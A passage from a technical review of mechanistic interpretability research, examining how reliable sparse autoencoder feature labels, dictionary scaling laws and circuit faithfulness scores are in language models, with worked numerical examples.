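Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early language model whose final layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as neurons. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a clear label within each of three datasets, but the label differed between datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described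 someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that most activated a neuron or were chosen at random. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' top-ten lists and 14 percent of the random sets. Across four text collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

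The two main reasons, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, are that each collection occupies its own region of activation space and that sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction within a collection therefore form a cluster of similar sentences. A few directions did have a stable meaning. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's range, but only 1.9 percent showed such a trend in all four collections.

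More varied text solves part of the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels may avoid the illusion because each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a diverse text collection. But it leaves weaker activations to future work, and a label can fit the strongest activations in every kind of text and still be wrong for weaker ones.

### Interpretability at different activation levels

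In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and mainly studied a dictionary with 4,096 entries. For each feature, they divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One author then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Higher-activation intervals fitted the feature's label better than lower ones.

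One feature responds to Arabic script, and its label can be checked directly because the characters identify the script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. Even 25 percent is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still evidence of Arabic script. But the label is wrong for three out of four tokens that barely activate the feature.

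Some apparent failures were errors in the test. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using a rule that recognized only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the feature was often active on text that the rule did not classify as DNA. In all but two of the displayed cases, the text was DNA that the rule had missed, for example because it contained spaces.

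Equal intervals remove the bias towards top examples, but they don't represent typical activity either. If 90 percent of a feature's activations fall in the lowest of eleven intervals, that interval still gets only one eleventh of the weight in an average over intervals.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations almost always matched the label, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, responded weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The researchers chose these four features because they had straightforward labels, so the typical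 feature may match its label less well.

They suggest several possible causes, which have different implications for the label. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. In either case, weak activations are meaningful, and the label should describe a degree. Alternatively, the error may be in the dictionary, whose direction may be slightly off. If it is 20 degrees away from the network's own feature, it picks up 94 percent of that feature's strength, but also 34 percent of the strength of any feature in the direction of the tilt. A strong activation of the other feature then looks like a weak activation of this one. Interference within the network would look similar.

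### Activations forced to 0 or 1

If a feature's exact strength carries information that its label leaves out, one remedy is to remove the strength. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried this with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which are similar but predict an MLP's output from its input. The continuous version keeps the k most active dictionary entries on each token and sets the others to zero. The binary version does the same, then replaces every remaining positive activation with 1, so an entry contributes the same vector whenever it is on.

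They trained both versions on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and scored 400 features from each, 100 in each of four layers. A second language model labeled each feature using 40 passages that covered all ten deciles of the feature's activation. It then used the label to judge 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature. It judged whole passages in the detection test and highlighted tokens in the fuzzing test. The F1 score penalizes both missed activations and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

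On the fuzzing test, binary transcoders matched or outperformed continuous ones in every layer and at every k. But their reconstructions were less accurate, and the model's loss rose more when Quirke and colleagues inserted them. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because a binary feature has the same strength whenever it is active. If a feature's true strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the best fixed value is 0.5, which leaves a quarter of the average squared strength unexplained.

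The binary transcoders also had more features that were active extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous feature exceeded 10 percent. These very frequent features tended to have low scores. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each score by how often the feature was active, the binary transcoders lost their advantage and the continuous ones scored slightly higher.

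A single feature can change the average score substantially when features are weighted by how often they are active. Suppose 999 features score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens, while one feature scores 0.3 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.70.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moves the information that weak activations would have carried into the frequent features. They suggest that responding to several unrelated things may be a property of neural activations that no dictionary can remove. The experiment shows that activation strengths contain information needed for accurate reconstruction, but not that the frequent features contain the same information, since they might instead compensate for the fixed step size of all the other features.

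The reversal also did not appear in SmolLM2-1.7B, which is more than ten times larger.

| Score in SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features count equally | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, all features count equally | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

These figures come from one training run, while the smaller model had three, so the conclusion that the problem simply moves elsewhere is tentative.

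High scores can also overstate how well a label fits. One binary feature labeled "search" scored perfectly on both tests although it did not respond to several occurrences of the word. The inactive examples were random passages, few of which contain anything about searching, so they were unlikely to include the occurrences the feature missed.

Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and deleted one group at a time. Nearly all the deletions had the same effect on the loss; the exceptions were two groups with very high scores. Over most of the range, activations that nobody could explain affected the loss about as much as those with a good label.

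### Activation plateaus

A network might still ignore activity that is weak enough, as the insensitivity to small disturbances mentioned in the previous section suggests. Stefan Heimersheim and several colleagues have studied this insensitivity in language models since 2024, and call the flat regions of the response "activation plateaus". The plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement, as one would expect if the layers gradually remove noise.

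Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether this robustness distinguishes features from other directions. They took the activation vector a at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and rotated it by an angle α towards a chosen direction, without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha)=\cos(\alpha)\,a+\sin(\alpha)\,|a|\,u,$$

where u is the part of the direction perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. They then measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau counts as broken when this movement reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce.

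They applied this to mixtures of two directions. If the network responds only to the overall size of a disturbance, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone, after allowing for their different sensitivities. If it responds to each feature separately, an even mixture has to be larger because it contains less of each. They modelled the response to a disturbance v as a function of

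$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p,$$

where the f's are the directions and the w's their sensitivities. An exponent p of 2 means no preference for the pure directions over their mixtures, and a higher p means that the network is more sensitive to the pure directions.

| Directions | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 |
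| Directions optimized for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variance) | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for matched texts held in five other language models, but the preference is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be larger than either direction alone by a factor of 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p). With p = 2.3, which is close to the median for matched texts, the mixture must be about 5 percent larger. It would have to be 41 percent larger if each direction had an independent threshold.

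The directions may only approximate the model's features, which would make the preference look smaller than it is. In the sparse denoising network from the previous section, where the true features are known, p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features.

These experiments support the view that language models dampen small disturbances somewhat selectively, but they do not establish that the models are correcting errors in features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that a model might instead be pulling unusual activations back towards the region where activations normally lie. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the pattern was less clear in individual response curves than in the averages.

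Plateaus also do not imply that weak features are irrelevant, because many can be active at once. Suppose 200 weak features point in perpendicular directions, each with 2 percent of the activation vector's length. Their sum has 28 percent of its length, and removing them all rotates the vector by about 16 degrees. In one of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's examples, a rotation of 20 degrees towards a gender direction changed what the model wrote about.

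### What happens when weak activity is removed

A direct test would set every activation below some cutoff to zero and measure the change in the model's output. Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero made features more specific without substantially increasing the reconstruction error, but they don't report the change in output. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small change in the output, because the output may be unusually sensitive to what was lost.

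The clearest evidence that weaker activity matters comes from the one-layer transformer. When Bricken and colleagues deleted the Arabic feature, predictions of Arabic script got worse even in texts where the feature was only about half as active as in the strongest examples, although the effect was smaller there. In this network, a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its strength, apart from a rescaling step, so there is no threshold below which it has no effect. Bricken and colleagues note that they have no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects in deeper models.

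Results from a deeper model suggest a threshold. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes experiments by Lindsey, who found that deleting a feature had a much larger effect than doubling its strength. Weakening the feature changed the output almost as much as deleting it, which suggests that what remained of the feature contributed little. However, these features were weakened artificially, and a feature that is weakly active without intervention may occur in quite different contexts.

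Strength is also an unreliable guide to a feature's effect when comparing different features. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says that he wants to be alone, and looked for the features that made it predict that he feels sad. The two with the largest effect represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Apart from features that respond to the start of any text, the three most active were the wish to be alone, the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and the word "alone", so choosing the top three by strength would have missed the sadness feature.

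### How much of a feature a label covers

The same label can seem poor or excellent depending on which tokens we count. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. Its label is right on 30 percent of the 900 tokens where the feature's strength is 0.5, and on 98 percent of the 100 tokens where its strength is 8.

| What we count | Share from weak activations | Share the label covers |
|---|---|---|
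| Number of activations | 90% | 37% |
| Total strength | 36% | 74% |
| Effect on the output, if proportional to strength squared | 3% | 96% |
| Effect on the output, if strengths below 1 have none | 0% | 98% |

The third row is realistic even for a network without plateaus. A common measure of a feature's effect is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. So if a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation strength, strong activations dominate the total.

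For the Arabic feature, 81 percent of activations are on Arabic text, and Bricken and colleagues' plot of activations weighted by strength shows that most of the total strength also comes from Arabic text. Of the three shares, the share of the effect is the most relevant for explaining behaviour but the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires removing the activations and running the rest of the model.

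A label that covers 98 percent of the effect can still fail to describe the cause of a particular output. If a model gives two next words probabilities of 50.5 and 49.5 percent, their logits differ by 0.02. A weak activation that shifts this difference by 0.05 can reverse their order. In this example, the label would be wrong for 70 percent of such activations.

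## Larger dictionaries and the part they leave unexplained

Even perfect labels would cover only the part of each activation that the sparse autoencoder's dictionary reproduces. Larger dictionaries reproduce more, so a list of features might converge on the full computation as the dictionary and its training data grow. That would require the reconstruction error to go to zero while the dictionary stayed usable, and separately trained dictionaries to agree on the features, neither of which has happened so far.

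### Reconstruction error and language-model loss

The standard loss, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, underestimates the strength of active features. If a single feature is active at strength s and its direction has length 1, the loss is smallest when its entry in z is s − λ/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore dropped the λ‖z‖₁ penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK version keeps only the k largest entries of z on each token and minimizes the reconstruction error alone. They trained their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million entries, on GPT-4 activations over 40 billion tokens.

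The simplest measure of a dictionary is how much of the activations' variance it explains. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Each used fewer than 300 active entries per token on average and explained at least 65 percent of the variance. A more demanding test is to replace the original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

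The result of that test depends on what it is compared with. On the loss recovery scale from the first section, where deleting the activations counts as zero, the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. Both figures can be true because language-model loss falls slowly with compute. For example, if deleting the activations raised the loss from 2 to 12, a recovery of 98.2 percent would bring it back to 2.18, and the remaining gap of 0.18 can correspond to a tenfold difference in compute.

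Neither measure requires anyone to understand the features. Gao and colleagues also ran a test on GPT-2 small that does. They described each dictionary entry by short patterns of tokens with wildcards, predicted its activations from the patterns alone, and substituted the resulting reconstruction into the model. This explained more of the model's performance than bigrams, a weak baseline that predicts each token from the one before it, and larger dictionaries did better than smaller ones.

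### The 2024 scaling law

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of n entries with k active at a time:

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k).$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is an irreducible term, which depends only on k. In their fit, α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26 and B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085). For 50 active entries this gives:

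| Dictionary entries | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| 16 million | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 4% | 19% | 23% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0% | 19% | 19% |

Halving the reducible error takes about 46 times as many entries. Allowing more active entries per token lowers the error without enlarging the dictionary. With 128 active entries instead of 50, the formula gives 23 percent for 16 million entries, the same as for a billion entries with 50 active, but the list of active features for each token is more than twice as long.

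The irreducible term surprised Gao and colleagues, but including it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that activations may also contain components, such as unstructured noise, that a sparse dictionary can hardly compress.

However, the term can't be a true limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry per token. If activations varied in 20 independent ways and we distinguished ten levels of each, such a dictionary would need 10^20 entries. The error therefore goes to zero only for a description that fails the first section's requirement of being simpler than the network. The practical question is how far the error falls while the dictionary is still small enough to use.

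Two other trends work against convergence. At fixed k, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as dictionary size n increases. The number of training tokens a GPT-4 dictionary needs also grows only as about n^0.65. A dictionary 16 times larger therefore trains on about 6 times as many tokens, and its average entry is active on only 38 percent as many tokens as an entry in the smaller dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that this trend has to break at some point, because entries would otherwise have almost no tokens to train on.

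### Features too rare to learn

The most optimistic explanation for the remainder is that it consists of ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens appears only about 40 times in 40 billion. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be before it has a feature for that concept.

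Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that features missing from the dictionary could by themselves produce a power law in the error. Suppose that every feature is either on or off, and that the i-th most common one is active on a share of tokens proportional to i^−(1+α). The best dictionary of N entries then covers the N most common features, and the error from the missing ones falls as N^(−α). If missing features were the only source of error, a larger dictionary and more data would eventually remove it.

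Many of the additional entries end up unused. Templeton and colleagues found that 2 percent of the entries in their smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live entries. Dead entries seem to be partly a training problem, since Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 percent in their largest dictionary.

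### Features that lie on curves

A feature may also have more than one dimension. A network might represent the time of day as a point on a circle. Four dictionary entries that point up, down, left and right can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two of them active at a time. But adding entries still lowers the sparsity penalty. With four entries, the strengths add up to 1.27 on average for a circle of radius 1. With eight equally spaced entries the sum is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006, because one entry then almost always points in nearly the right direction.

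When Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, the entries tiled the circle in this way, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of entries. A dictionary might therefore use entries to tile common features when it could use them to represent rare ones.

Suppose the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β) when the dictionary devotes n entries to it. Minimizing the total loss gives feature i a number of entries proportional to

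$$p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\ \propto\ i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)},$$

where p_i is the share of tokens on which it is active. If β is larger than α, this declines slowly enough that the number of features found stays proportional to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take up most of the dictionary, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger finds 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation with just one such feature, the most common one, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

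Nobody knows which case applies to language models, because the true frequencies and shapes of their features are unknown. Michaud and colleagues found that when the points on their artificial surfaces also varied in distance from the centre, the dictionaries did not tile them, and the loss levelled off early. If real features vary in strength like this, tiling may not be a serious problem.

Curvature can also cause error directly. The tangent plane is the best flat approximation to a curved surface near a point, and the gap between them grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.2 along the curve leaves a gap of about 0.02, and moving 0.4 leaves a gap of about 0.08. Two active entries can still reproduce a circle, because it lies in a plane. But k active entries span at most k dimensions, so they can't fully reproduce a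 surface that bends through more than k.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 published sparse autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent α at 50 active entries varied considerably between layers. It was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through the network, where it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at the same relative depth. So the constants in the 2024 law, which came from a single layer, are not universal.

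A measure of the activations' curvature explained 93 percent of the variation in α across the 42 layers of the larger model, and 87 percent when Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer from the others. Layers with greater curvature gained less from larger dictionaries. Because curvature also changes with depth, they held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted α there from either geometry or smooth functions of depth. Curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally) predicted α better than the functions of depth in both models.

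They then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionaries grew, and curvature explained 9 percent. Curvature explained 51 percent of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and dimension explained 23 percent. Dictionaries reconstructed the completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

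The artificial surfaces provide good evidence that curvature can cause a persistent error. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, which is too few to tell a slow decline in error from a floor. Only six layers allowed an estimate of the floor, and the larger dictionaries also received different amounts of training. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

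### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They fitted a linear map B that predicts the error from the original activation, which splits the activation into three parts:

$$h=\hat h+Bh+r.$$

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, Bh is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error. Missing features should mostly end up in the linear error. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction φ, the error contains φ times that feature's strength, which the dot product φ·h estimates.

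In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation. Small and large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens.

In middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but for a fixed number of active entries the nonlinear error stayed about the same. If this continues at larger sizes, as Engels and colleagues expect, the total error would not fall below the nonlinear error. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off somewhat above that level, so some linear error would remain too.

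The nonlinear error also behaves less like a collection of missing features than the linear error does. A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well, and learned less interpretable features, than one trained on the linear error. The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance, since each part of the error raised the language-model loss roughly in proportion to its size.

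Other methods can reduce this error, even though a larger dictionary doesn't. Engels and colleagues reduced it slightly by searching more carefully for the active entries, and reduced it more by adding a linear prediction from the sparse autoencoders of earlier components. Some of the error therefore comes from describing one layer at a time with a fast encoder.

### Whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful

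In an experiment described by Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee (2024) compared reconstruction errors with random errors of the same length. The reconstruction errors raised the language-model loss more, and Zaher and colleagues report a difference of up to several-fold, depending on the layer. This suggested that dictionaries systematically miss something the model relies on.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later traced the result largely to the choice of comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary, so the model may be insensitive to it. When the researchers replaced the random errors with errors pointing from one real activation towards another, the excess disappeared.

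Reconstruction errors are thus about as harmful as a comparable step towards another input's activation, so the harm they cause is not evidence of a special defect. A small error can still do considerable damage because it lies in directions that the model uses. Researchers who trace circuits through dictionary features therefore have to track the error separately.

### Splitting and absorption

Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Bussmann and colleagues that larger dictionaries add both new features and finer versions of old ones, so the old features may not keep their meaning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This split makes the description clearer, but others only produce detectors for particular words. There may be no natural dictionary size at which splitting stops.

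Absorption is worse because it makes a feature's label wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed its direction.

Absorption can lower the training loss. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both features are present at strength 1 on the word "short". Using two separate entries adds a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. In a TopK dictionary, the combined entry takes up one of the k places instead of two. A larger dictionary has room for more of these combined entries, so we can't expect increasing its size alone to eliminate absorption.

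Researchers can detect absorption with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept. If the probe responds to "short" but the general feature does not, and another active feature's direction matches the probe's, that other feature has probably absorbed the concept. This method requires knowing in advance which concept to look for.

### Different seeds, different features

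In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on one feedforward (MLP) block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. Features differed between seeds across three language models, two datasets and several kinds of sparse autoencoder.

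An overlap of 30 percent does not by itself rule out a single true list of features. If the network had about 437,000 equally learnable features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share 30 percent. In that case, the overlap should rise towards 100 percent as the dictionaries grow. The simple theory of rare features, however, predicts near-complete agreement at every size, because the best dictionary always contains the most common features. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary.

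Accuracy also conflicts with stability. TopK reconstructs activations better than the older L1 version at the same sparsity, but Paulo and Belrose found that its features depend more on the seed. More training data may not help much either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses. That fits the evidence, although broader groups of features seem to be more reproducible than individual ones.

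### Features in random networks

If readable features reveal what a network has learned, an untrained network shouldn't have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that automated scores for how well labels fit features did not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights.

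A likely reason is that text itself is sparse. Any one word is absent from most positions, and a random layer still gives different words different activations, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for a word or topic even though the network has learned nothing about it. The features of a trained network may still be real, but a good interpretability score is not evidence that training put them there. That evidence has to come from comparing the trained network with a random one, or from changing the feature and observing a specific effect on the output.

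### Testing features against fake copies

Even a test against the model's task can mislead when a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, because some entries will correlate with any task by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposed using knockoffs, a statistical method, to control these false discoveries.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real features have, but no connection to the labels beyond what the real features already carry. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the features and their copies together, and each feature j gets the score

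$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where β_j is the classifier's weight for the feature and β̃_j its weight for the copy. A feature unrelated to the labels is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates how many of the scores above t are false. The method picks the smallest t that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries below a chosen level, here 10 percent.

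Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative. Of the 32,768 entries in the dictionary, he tested the 512 with the highest average activation, and 129 passed.

Enkhbayar interprets the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlation, but a feature can fail the test and still be real. A feature for Arabic script, for example, would fail a test for sentiment in English film reviews. The method also shows only that a feature carries information about the labels, not that the model uses it. Its guarantee requires the copies to imitate the features' distribution accurately, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution. Sparse autoencoder activations are often exactly zero and never negative. The proposal is a sensible correction for testing many features at once, but it cannot establish which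 features of a network are real.

### When theory guarantees recovery

Dictionary learning does have recovery theorems. They start from the assumption that activations have the form

$$h=D^*z^*+\varepsilon,$$

where D* contains the true feature directions, z* is sparse and the noise ε is small. The most one can ask for is D* up to the order and scale of its entries. To guarantee this, the theory needs several conditions.

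1. The activations must really be sparse sums of fixed directions. Curved features and dense components violate this.
2. The directions must overlap little, a property known as low coherence.
3. The features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.
4. There must be enough examples of each feature, and training must find the best dictionary, not merely a good one.

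The second condition is very demanding. Even if the dictionary is known, a classical result guarantees that a code with k active features is the sparsest possible one only if

$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. For 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.2, so the guarantee covers only two or three active features. No arrangement of that many directions can extend it beyond 16, whereas the dictionaries for language models use dozens or hundreds. This is a worst-case bound, and recovery usually works for many more active features when the directions are random. But features in a language model are unlikely to have random directions or to occur independently, and Barez and colleagues consider high coherence probably unavoidable there.

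Researchers can also change the network to fit the theory. Barez and colleagues describe work by Miller and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a language model together with its sparse autoencoder while pushing the dictionary's directions closer to perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but these features belong to the fine-tuned model and may differ from the original model's.

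## Circuits that match on tested inputs and fail elsewhere

Even a complete dictionary would only list what each layer represents. A circuit is a claim about how the network uses those representations to produce a behaviour. Researchers test such claims on a sample of similar prompts, using one method of switching off the rest of the network, except in tasks small enough for a compact proof. At any width, a circuit can pass this test and still fail on other prompts or with another method of switching off the rest.

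### Ablation and the faithfulness score

Ablation means overwriting some of a network's activations while it runs. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation replaces them with their average over a set of similar prompts, and resample ablation replaces them with activations from a different prompt. The last two methods keep whatever the prompts have in common and remove only the information that varies between them.

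The most studied circuit in a language model is a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. It performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The faithfulness score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, so 100 percent is a perfect match. A negative score usually means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit.

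Suppose that four prompts give these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 160% |
| 2 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −25% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 400% |
| Average logit difference | 3.0 | 2.85 | 95% |

The circuit scores 95 percent because its errors cancel in the average. It is close to the full model only on the third prompt, and on the second it predicts the wrong name. The score also depends on the order of the calculation, since averaging the four percentages instead of the logit differences gives 158 percent.

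### How the method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that both problems affect the real IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 percent, calculated from the average logit differences. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gave a substantially higher score. The middle half of these percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

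A circuit's score also depends on the type of ablation. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations produced scores below zero. This makes circuits hard to compare across papers, since no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used the same procedure.

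Part of the disagreement arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr models, which are tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so the correct algorithm is known. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are an x. This calculation requires the number of characters so far, which the model gets from position numbers supplied by one connection. Because these numbers are the same for every input, resample ablation replaces them with identical numbers, and the circuit works without the connection. Zero ablation sets them to zero, so the circuit has to include the connection.

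Three automatic circuit-finding methods used or approximated resample ablation, but earlier work judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires and found them imperfect. Miller and colleagues instead judged them against the circuit that resample ablation requires and had all three ablate connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. For the IOI task, the researchers suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name.

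### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A score of 87 percent also needs a standard of comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three strict tests.

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
2. Independence: after removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
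3. Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers add to it.

The tests covered six circuits, two of which were compiled Tracr programs. Among the others, the induction circuit completes repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

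| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20 percent of those in the IOI circuit, with little change in faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks 90 percent as large as the whole model.

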